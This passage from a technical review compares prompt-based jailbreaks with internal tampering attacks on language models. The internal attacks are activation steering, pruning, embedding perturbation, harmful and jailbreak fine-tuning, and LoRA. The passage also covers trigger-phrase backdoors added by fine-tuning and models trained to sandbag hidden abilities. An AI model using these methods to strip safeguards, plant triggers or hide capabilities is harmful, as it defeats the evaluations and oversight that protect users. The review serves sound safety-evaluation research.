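*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) varied the method used to train models to refuse, whereas Labunets varied the refusals themselves. It tried three methods on each of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Plain fine-tuning trained the model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added a written explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. Preference optimisation trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

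In all three models, plain fine-tuning and preference optimisation produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's strength peaked in the middle-to-late layers under the first two methods, but rose gradually through the network under reasoning-augmented training.

Preference optimisation gave the best protection against one set of jailbreak prompts in Llama, which then succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 34.3% after plain fine-tuning and 6.7% after reasoning-augmented training. But resisting prompts didn't make the model stable under steering. The team pushed each version of Llama towards refusal and gave it 200 MMLU questions:

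| Steering strength α | Plain fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Guessing would get about 25% on these four-choice questions, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Gemma's scores stayed stable under steering, between 53% and 55% after plain fine-tuning. Qwen's scores changed little when the team steered the layers that contributed most to carrying out a refusal, but collapsed when it steered the layers where the refusal direction was strongest.

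Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety and general ability lie in separate directions in Gemma but are mixed in Llama. That may be right, but part of the difference could come from the size of the activations, which varies between models. The same $\alpha$ can be a large change relative to one model's activations and a small change relative to another's.

Steering can also fail when it targets the wrong part of the model. Steering the reasoning-trained Gemma towards refusal cut jailbreak success by 18.8 percentage points at the layers with the strongest refusal direction, but by only 5.8 points at the layers that seemed to carry out the refusal. When the team steered a single attention component in Llama, the model repeated one token or restated the question, so the team could not reliably measure the attack success rate.

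Their comparison of training methods isn't perfectly controlled, because preference optimisation used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. There was also some noise. When they ran one trained model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer. But the collapse in Llama is far too large for such noise to explain. An evaluator who reports an attack success rate for a steered model should also report how well the model can still answer ordinary questions.

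### Pruning and optimised perturbations

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually those that seem to contribute least to its outputs. Developers use it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Attackers who use it need access to the weights but no examples of harmful answers, and it takes much less compute than training. Removing too many weights damages everything the model does.

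Che and colleagues included pruning among their attacks on models that had been through unlearning. Pruning, like ablation, only removes parts of a model. If the model then answers questions on a supposedly forgotten subject better, the knowledge was probably still there and some of the deleted weights were helping to suppress it. If its answers don't improve, the knowledge may still be there, suppressed by weights that the evaluator kept.

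Instead of calculating a direction from averages, an evaluator can have an optimiser search for the most effective change. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Prompt search has to choose among embeddings that belong to real tokens. An embedding attack can move anywhere nearby. Write $e(x)$ for the embeddings of prompt $x$ and $y_x$ for the answer the evaluator wants. The attack looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the wanted answers as likely as possible:

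$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_x -\log p\big(y_x \mid e(x) + \delta\big)$$

If each embedding were a single number and the vocabulary had only three tokens, at 1, 2 and 4, the optimiser might find that 2.7 works best, although no one could type a token with that value. A latent perturbation does the same thing to the activations at a deeper layer.

Both attacks need gradients as well as the ability to change activations. Che and colleagues found that their internal attacks needed fewer forward and backward passes through the model than the best input attacks. This is probably because an optimiser can adjust internal values smoothly but has to try replacement tokens one at a time.

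The results of these attacks are easy to misread because the attacks have so much freedom. With a large enough $\delta$, an optimiser can force a model to produce almost any text, including the correct answer to a question whose answer the model never learned. The answer then comes from the perturbation. Che and colleagues dealt with this by requiring each attack to work for any prompt. One fixed perturbation can't encode the separate answers to a whole exam, so if it raises the score on new questions, most of the knowledge must come from the model. An attack that works on only one prompt is much weaker evidence of that knowledge. Neither kind of attack shows whether any real prompt could have the same effect. An attack may also fail only because $\varepsilon$ was too small or the optimiser got stuck.

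### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuning attack uses the same procedure as ordinary training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt in example $i$, $u_i$ the user's message, $a_i$ the answer that the model should learn to give, and $m$ the number of examples. If the model gives the desired answer a probability of 0.01, that example adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts this to about 0.1. The algorithm calculates how each weight affects the sum, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

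Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A common training algorithm, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, on top of the gradient itself, so there are about three extra numbers for every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

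$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses rank 8, and notes that the extra memory now grows with the size of the adapter, which is tiny compared with the full matrix.

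The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the change can alter a layer's output. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a trained model to a new task mostly requires low-rank changes. For GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, although the full matrices had a rank as high as 12,288.

A rank-1 adapter on each of the edited matrices could reproduce the entire weight-editing attack described earlier. Setting $B = -r$ and $A = r^\top W_0$ gives $W_0 + BA = (I - rr^\top)W_0$, which is the edit that removes the refusal direction from a module's output. Training can also produce changes that no one would have worked out from average activations.

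LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The remaining memory mostly holds the model, which still has to run during training, so a home computer still can't fine-tune the largest models. The trained adapter took up only 35 megabytes. Once someone adds $BA$ to the original weights, the model runs as fast as before.

### What the training examples contain

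Fine-tuning attacks differ in their training data. Harmful fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Harmless-data fine-tuning uses ordinary examples, and may weaken safeguards even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds a jailbreak to the harmful training requests, then uses the same jailbreak when prompting the fine-tuned model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as teaching the model to be susceptible to that jailbreak.

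Qi and colleagues were the first to show clearly how few examples harmful fine-tuning needs. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, then tested both models on 330 harmful instructions that covered 11 kinds of prohibited use and did not appear in the training data. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often a model's answers got the most harmful score.

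| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 teaching an obedient identity, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A standard set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The identity figures are the team's highest from several training runs. The starting rates differ because each kind of training used its own system prompt.

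Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama took five updates to the weights. Ten examples can't teach a model the content of answers to hundreds of unrelated requests, so the training must have mainly made the model less likely to refuse. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could weaken them without noticing. The developer's own safety tests would then no longer describe the model its customers use.

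A provider that controls the training can reduce the damage by adding examples of safe behaviour. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. This doesn't help with an open-weight model, since the attacker would leave the safe examples out.

Attackers can also use fine-tuning to add harmful behavior that appears mainly when a request contains a trigger phrase. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it, so an ordinary safety test after training would have missed most of the problem.

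Fine-tuning requires access to either the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Fine-tuning an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on H100s, which are chips common in data centres.

Jailbreak-tuning usually left the models capable. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues tested had about the same MMLU scores as before, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower. But an attack optimized only for harmfulness can make a model much less capable. In *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on a harder version of MMLU from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this much may agree to every harmful request but give answers too poor to be of much use to a criminal.

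Fine-tuning can restore a model's knowledge as well as its willingness to comply. Che and colleagues used at most 16 updates and 128 examples to restore much of the biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove through unlearning. This speed suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the model, although some of the training examples were biology papers and could have taught it a little. With longer training on more material, it would be harder to rule out that the model had learned the biology from the new examples.

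A failed fine-tuning attack proves little unless the evaluator has tried a range of settings. Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate was 50.0% after training on ten harmful examples and 80.3% after fifty. An evaluator who stopped at ten would have concluded that the model's safeguards were much harder to remove than they were.

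## Do input attacks and internal attacks rank models in the same order?

Evaluators often test models to compare them, for example to choose between two safety methods or to check that a new version is safer than the last. If internal attacks and prompts ranked models in the same order, evaluators could use whichever takes fewer resources. The evidence so far suggests the rankings often differ. Internal attacks, especially fine-tuning, seem better at giving a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve (usually too high, rarely too low) than at ranking models.

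Most of the evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who attacked 74 versions of one small model and compared the results attack by attack.

### How the experiment worked

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024. They applied eight unlearning methods to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, saving eight copies of the model at even intervals during each run. Those 64 copies, plus one that other researchers had released, made 65 unlearned models. The other nine were ready-made versions of the same model that differed in how they handled harmful requests.

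Each model faced five input attacks and six internal ones. The input attacks were two gradient-guided searches, a search guided by token probabilities, a method in which another model writes and revises the attack text, and a prompt that the team wrote by hand. The internal attacks were a perturbation of the embeddings, a perturbation of the activations at a deeper layer, pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text, and two stronger kinds of fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one that adjusted every weight. For the unlearned models, the stronger fine-tuning used biology papers. (Despite the limit of 16 updates and 128 examples in the paper's main text, its appendix lists some runs with 400 examples and up to 50 updates.)

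None of the unlearning methods had trained the model against the prompts used in the five input attacks, so Che and colleagues treat these attacks as stand-ins for ones that nobody has invented yet.

They measured the unlearned models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that someone could misuse. Guessing gets about 25%, and the original model got 70%. A low score alone doesn't make unlearning a success, because a model that has forgotten how to write sentences will also fail a biology test. The team's unlearning score subtracts the general ability a model lost from the hazardous knowledge it lost:

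$$S = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{W(M) - W(\text{guessing})}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned model, $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $U$ is general ability. Half of $U$ comes from a test of long written answers and a quarter from each of two multiple-choice exams. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that guesses at random on WMDP-Bio but keeps all its general ability.

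Representation rerouting (RR) had the best score. It lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by only 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) lowered biology accuracy nearly as much, but it scored 0.09 because general ability fell by 0.38, mostly because the model could barely write.

### The order of the eight unlearning methods

For each method, the team published results for the copy with the highest unlearning score. The table shows each copy's WMDP-Bio accuracy before any attack, after the most successful input attack, and after the most successful internal attack. Lower accuracy means better protection.

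| Method | How it suppresses the knowledge | No attack | Best input attack | Best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and other text well | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous topics to unrelated directions | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
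| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| PB&J | Projects activations in ways that mostly harm the hazardous topic | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text and preserves them elsewhere | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate someone without the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU + LAT | Adds attacks on activations to RMU's training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

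The order changes a lot between the last two columns. GradDiff was the best protected of the eight against prompts but the second worst against internal attacks. RMU was sixth against prompts but second best against internal attacks.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises this kind of agreement in one number. It is 1 when two orders match exactly, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

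$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 96.5, which gives 1 − 579/504 ≈ −0.15, or −0.16 after correcting for the two methods tied at 0.64. Che and colleagues don't report this figure. It was calculated here using the accuracies in their paper, and it is weak evidence on its own.

With only eight models, a result of −0.16 would be compatible with a true rank correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6, even if the models were a random sample of unlearning methods. They aren't a random sample, because the team chose the best copy for each method. Four of the accuracies after input attacks are spaced only one point apart, from 0.27 to 0.30. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves an accuracy near 0.30 by more than a point, so a slightly different test could have reordered those four.

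GradDiff and TAR also wrote so poorly that no one would release them, but they don't explain the disagreement, since the rank correlation for the other six models is −0.23. The choice of ranking measure matters more. If all eight models are ranked by how much accuracy each attack added, rather than the accuracy it reached, the rank correlation becomes roughly +0.3. ELM, for example, gained the most from both kinds of attack. Both measures are reasonable, since accuracy reached shows how much hazardous knowledge an attacker ends up with, and accuracy added shows how much the attack achieved. Because the choice between them can change the sign of the correlation, the safest reading is that these eight models show no reliable correlation in either direction.

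### Correlation, rank agreement and a cautious estimate

Evaluators might want three different things from an internal attack, and papers often don't distinguish them. The first is results that closely follow a straight line when plotted against another attack's results, which ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures. The second is the same ordering of models, which rank correlation measures. The third is a cautious estimate, meaning one at least as high as the real figure.

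Suppose the best prompts succeed against four models 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, and an evaluator tries three internal attacks, P, Q and R, on the same models:

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Correlation with prompts | Rank correlation with prompts | At least as high as prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | | | |
| P | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 1 | 1 | Never |
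| Q | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | −1 | −1 | Always |
| R | 41% | 42% | 43% | 99% | 0.79 | 1 | Always |

Doubling attack P's results predicts the prompt results exactly, but an evaluator who took the undoubled results at face value would be falsely reassured. Attack Q gives a cautious estimate for every model but ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. Attack R ranks them correctly but greatly exaggerates the modest gap between models C and D in the prompt results.

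An evaluator choosing between two safety methods needs attacks that rank the resulting models correctly. For deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, a cautious estimate matters more than the ranking, because underestimating the danger is the more serious mistake. The results for all 65 unlearned models cover correlation and how cautious the estimates are, so they can't directly show whether input attacks and internal attacks rank models in the same order.

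### The results for all 65 models

Models that lost more of their protection under several internal attacks (embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning and harmless fine-tuning) also tended to lose more under input attacks. These correlations weight each model by its unlearning score, so broken models such as the TAR copies had little effect on them.

The correlations are probably stronger than they would be for 65 unrelated models. The copies came from eight training runs, and the team warns that they aren't independent. An early copy may have lost little of its biology knowledge, which leaves little for any attack to recover, while a later copy has lost much more. Two attacks that work in different ways could then both recover more over the course of a run. The weighting reduces this effect, because copies with little unlearning have low scores, but it doesn't remove it.

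Stronger fine-tuning gave the most cautious estimates. The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tried an AISI input attack known only to the team members affiliated with AISI, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. The internal attacks correlated less strongly with the AISI attack than with the standard input attacks, although pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with it.

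In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the paper, Casper (2025) suggested pruning as a rough gauge of how a model would respond to unknown prompts. Pruning would be convenient because in this experiment it needed 224 forward passes and no gradients, while one of the gradient-guided searches took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

Internal attacks seem less useful when the subject of the test changes. AISI also had its own test of hazardous biology, and scores on it correlated with WMDP-Bio at 0.64. The team checked whether internal attacks on WMDP-Bio could predict the variation in AISI scores that this correlation left unexplained. Most of the correlations were weak, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again exceptions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an internal attack on one set of questions will predict how a model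 will do on another.

### What three components can and can't explain

Principal component analysis is a way to find a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of results. Che and colleagues applied it to a table of gains in WMDP-Bio accuracy, with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks, and weighted the rows by unlearning score. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms, and Casper made the same argument in his talk.

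Eleven wholly unrelated attacks would need far more than three patterns to explain their variation, so at least some of the attacks are related. But this doesn't mean that internal attacks rank models in the same order as input attacks. If the five input attacks were perfectly correlated with each other, the six internal attacks were perfectly correlated with each other, and the two groups were uncorrelated, two patterns would explain all of the variation.

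The real results lean somewhat in this direction. Correlations between pairs of input attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so the five columns are nearly redundant. The internal attacks correlated more weakly with the input attacks and with one another. The most important of the three patterns separated the two stronger fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved most like the input attacks that don't use gradients.

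### Do internal attacks improve predictions?

Che and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator who already has some input attacks would learn more by adding internal ones. They trained linear regressions to predict the worst result that any input attack would achieve on a model from the results of a few other attacks. To simulate an unfamiliar model, they left out every copy made with one unlearning method, fitted the regression to the rest, and predicted the results for the copies they had left out. With four attacks as predictors, allowing internal attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

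The comparison favours internal attacks. For each number of predictors, the team compared the best set made only of input attacks with the best set overall. The best set overall can never do worse, because sets made only of input attacks are also candidates. The team used six input attacks here, counting AISI's, and held one out at a time. That leaves five ways to choose four input attacks, but 330 ways to choose four attacks once the six internal ones are available. With so many more sets to choose from, some of the improvement could be luck.

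The team argues, reasonably, that the true benefit is larger, though the experiment can't confirm it. The two most effective input attacks were both gradient-guided searches, and their results correlated at 0.88, so either one was already a good guide to the other. A new kind of prompt might resemble existing prompts much less, in which case a varied set of attacks would help more.

Internal attacks helped predict only the worst case. When the team predicted the success of every input attack and averaged the results, adding internal attacks brought no consistent improvement. Input attacks predicted the success of other input attacks better than internal attacks did.

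### How the results fit together

Internal attacks can correlate with prompts across 65 models, yet the eight best copies show no agreement in rank. The main reason is that the two results are largely about different internal attacks. The correlations are for gentler ones, such as pruning and harmless fine-tuning. The "best internal attack" column in the table mostly reflects the stronger fine-tuning, which recovered more than 30 points of accuracy from every method that left the model fluent. These stronger attacks also stood apart from the rest in the component analysis.

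The selection of the eight copies probably matters too. The full set of 65 models ranges from some that had lost a little biology knowledge to some that had lost nearly all of it. The selected eight had all lost most of it, and their accuracies after the best input attack span only 12 points. A relationship that is visible across a wide range often disappears within a narrow part of it.

A cautious estimate doesn't depend on either kind of agreement. Fine-tuning could beat the prompts on 64 of 65 models just by recovering nearly everything from nearly every model. Across the eight copies, average accuracy was 0.32 after the best input attack and 0.61 after the best internal one. An evaluator using fine-tuning to predict the effect of these prompts would usually have overestimated it by about 29 points.

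An estimate that high has limited value. Seven of the eight methods ended up between 0.57 and 0.71, close to the original model's 0.70, so an evaluator could have got a similarly cautious estimate without running any attack, by assuming that unlearning had achieved nothing. Fine-tuning is much more informative when it fails, because a model that still can't answer the questions after serious fine-tuning is unlikely to answer them in response to prompts either. In the table, only TAR comes close to this, with 0.36 after the best internal attack and 0.29 after the best prompt, but TAR had lost most of its general ability.

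Casper had this use in mind when he argued that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for a closed model. He acknowledged that leading models were still far from that resistance. According to the paper, a single update using non-hazardous biology papers raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

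### The jailbreak experiment

Unlearning suppresses knowledge, but most safeguards on public models make the model refuse requests. Che and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the nine ready-made versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, with methods that included RR, TAR and latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations during training. The ninth was a helpful-only model. An automated grader scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests.

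Fine-tuning again gave high estimates, increasing compliance more than the best of the five input attacks did in eight of the nine models. The exception was the helpful-only model, presumably because it already complied with most requests.

The team found no reliable evidence of a correlation between internal attacks and the five input attacks, and attributes this to having only nine models. That explanation is reasonable, because with nine points a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so it doesn't show that there is none. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but this adds little evidence because nine models can't vary in many independent ways.

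The team then tested Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The internal attacks correlated well with Cascade, which is encouraging because it was the input attack least like the others. But they generally didn't outperform it, so for these models, fine-tuning did not give a conservative estimate of what the strongest available prompts could do.

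This fits the unlearning results, where fine-tuning exceeded the prompt attack less often when the prompt attack was better. Fine-tuning did worse than the standard prompts on one of 65 models and worse than AISI's attack on five. Part of the difference may come from comparing a multi-turn attack with internal attacks that the team tested on single messages. Fine-tuning a model and then questioning it over several turns would probably give a higher estimate.

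The prompts in the main experiment may also have been too weak. Che and colleagues required every attack to work for any question, but a real attacker can write a different prompt for each question. The prompts may also have been poorly suited to some defences. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) notes reports that the best-known gradient-guided search is ineffective against RMU and similar methods, and uses a version adapted to unlearning instead. RR, RepNoise and RMU all work by disrupting activations, so some of their low scores after input attacks could reflect an unsuitable search, just as the image classifiers seemed robust until attackers adapted. Better prompts might change both the order in the table and the count of 64 out of 65.

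### Different prompt attacks can disagree too

A difference in how input and internal attacks rank models would mean less if two sets of input attacks disagreed just as much. Hong and colleagues tested five small open-weight models with two sets of input attacks: 16 that need only black-box access, and four that need white-box access but still change only the prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests with no attack | Average over 16 black-box attacks | Average over 4 white-box prompt attacks |
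|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 48.3% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 30.7% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% |

Ministral-8B looks the safest under the black-box attacks but the second least safe under the white-box ones. Qwen3-8B moves from second least safe to second safest. The rank correlation between the two groups is about −0.10, whether each model is judged by its average result or by the single most successful attack in each group. Both correlations were calculated for this report from the published percentages. Five models are too few to show that the true correlation is near zero, but the order clearly can change even when the attacks leave the models' internals untouched.

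Ministral probably did well against the black-box attacks because it couldn't understand many of the disguised requests. Without any attack, it complied with 55.2% of the harmful requests. On average, the black-box attacks turned 38.9% of its answers from harmful to harmless, compared with 23.5% for the white-box attacks.

The averages also hide wide variation between attacks. Each model's attack success rate had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across the four white-box attacks, so replacing one attack could have changed the order of the models. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that removing a single method reversed some of their comparisons between kinds of attack.

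This makes the disagreement in the eight unlearned models harder to interpret. Some of it probably reflects a real difference between resisting prompts and resisting tampering, but evaluators would expect some disagreement between any two small sets of attacks. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to check whether input attacks agree with each other more than with internal attacks. On the 65 unlearned models, the input attacks did agree more with each other, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, which is the best evidence so far that the difference is real.

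### Internal attacks also disagree with each other

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a second test of the 65-model result. It studied 12 unlearning methods on the same base model and also used the WMDP benchmark. It compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In relearning, the attacker trains the model on some of the material that unlearning was meant to remove, while out-of-domain fine-tuning uses unrelated material.

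Methods that push a model's predictions on hazardous text away from the original model's generally held up better against relearning, while methods that disrupt the activations held up better against out-of-domain fine-tuning. An evaluator who reported only "resistance to fine-tuning" could therefore recommend either type of method, depending on the fine-tuning data.

Fan and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreak prompts followed resistance to relearning more closely than resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning. By contrast, in Che and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text was among the attacks whose results most closely tracked those of prompt attacks, while fine-tuning on biology papers tracked them less closely. The two studies therefore differ on which internal attacks better predict resistance to prompts, even though they used the same base model and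 subject.

Differences in how the studies measured knowledge may explain some of this. Fan and colleagues point out that the earlier study used only multiple-choice accuracy, and they added open-ended questions. Multiple-choice tests often made unlearning look more successful than it was. The studies also used different prompts and a different mix of methods. It would be unwise to choose one internal attack as the standard substitute for jailbreaks until someone tries both sets of attacks on both sets of models.

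Steering raises the same problem. An earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, used models trained to hide an ability, and found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring it out but activation steering couldn't. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used a different steering method, chose more carefully which parts of the model to steer, and matched fine-tuning on models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The improvement came from better steering rather than weaker models, so a ranking based on the older method would have mostly reflected that method's limits.

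### Measurement noise

Even if two attacks measured the same weakness, noise would keep their results from matching perfectly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety benchmark results after seemingly trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model. If a model's score can change noticeably between runs, a single run can't reliably rank two similar models.

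There is a standard way to allow for this. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models by which prompts break them, and estimates each prompt's success from only 20 answers. To correct for the noise, it divides the observed correlation $r$ by a term that depends on how repeatable each model's results are:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

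The reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ come from splitting each model's answers into two halves and checking how well the halves agree. If the observed correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is $0.50 / \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.77$. Evaluators could make the same correction for input and internal attacks by running each attack on each model several times. A low corrected correlation would then be much better evidence that the two kinds of attack rank models differently.

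In the same work, pairs of models that shared a pre-training run tended to break on more similar prompts than pairs trained separately on the same kind of data. All 74 versions in Che and colleagues' experiments descend from one pre-training run, so their weaknesses may be more alike than those of models from different companies. The correlations between attacks could be different for models with less in common.

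### Larger and newer models

No one seems to have repeated the full comparison on larger or more recent models. Researchers have tested such models with prompts or with internal attacks, but have rarely used both on the same models with the same requests and definition of success.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine internal attacks on 21 open-weight models, each with many settings. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and ignored any attack that lowered a model's score on a general exam by more than 10%. Among models with seven or eight billion weights and no special defences, the worst scores after an attack all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. Differences that small are almost no use for telling which model is safer. In a smaller follow-up, larger models were no better protected, at least up to 70 billion weights. LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct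 to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight versions.

Prompt attacks can produce the same bunching. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested a multi-turn prompt attack on ten models, using 100 harmful requests for each. The smallest model, with 12 billion weights, and two of the largest, with 675 billion and a trillion, all complied with at least 97% of the requests. When nearly every model fails under both kinds of attack, the models look equally bad on both, which doesn't help in choosing between them. An informative comparison needs models with intermediate failure rates, or a measure that can still separate models when nearly all of them fail, such as the effort an attack takes.

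*Activation Surgery* (2026) tested an internal attack on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a suitable model for the comparison, but left out prompt attacks. Its reasons were that prompt attacks assume a different kind of attacker and that papers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, however vague. Those are good reasons not to compare figures from separate papers, but a team that ran both attacks itself could have used one definition of success.

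For leading closed models, only the developers and the few outsiders they trust with the weights could make this comparison. The most useful study would include models from separate pre-training runs, prompt attacks that adapt to each model, and repeated runs to measure the noise. It would also include some models with unusually strong defences, since their positions in the two rankings are most likely to differ. For example, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) says that models hardened with latent adversarial training may resist a particular prompt attack but still be vulnerable to steering. It recommends that benchmarks report vulnerability to prompts and to steering separately. The evidence on rankings supports this, and a single combined score would hide which of the two a safety method had improved.

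## How do hardened models fare when every kind of attack is tried?

Developers have tried to harden models so that their safeguards survive tampering. Hardened models usually do well against the attacks their developers had in mind, but nearly all fail at least one attack when other researchers try a wider range. The most resistant models have often lost much of their general ability.

### How the defences work

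Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trains a model against simulated tampering. The training algorithm copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for several steps as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In slightly simplified form, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the quantity that training minimises as

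$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The first term is large when the attacked copy is harmful, the second is large when the original model loses useful abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The developer chooses the set of simulated attacks, $A$, and the formula doesn't guarantee protection against attacks outside that set.

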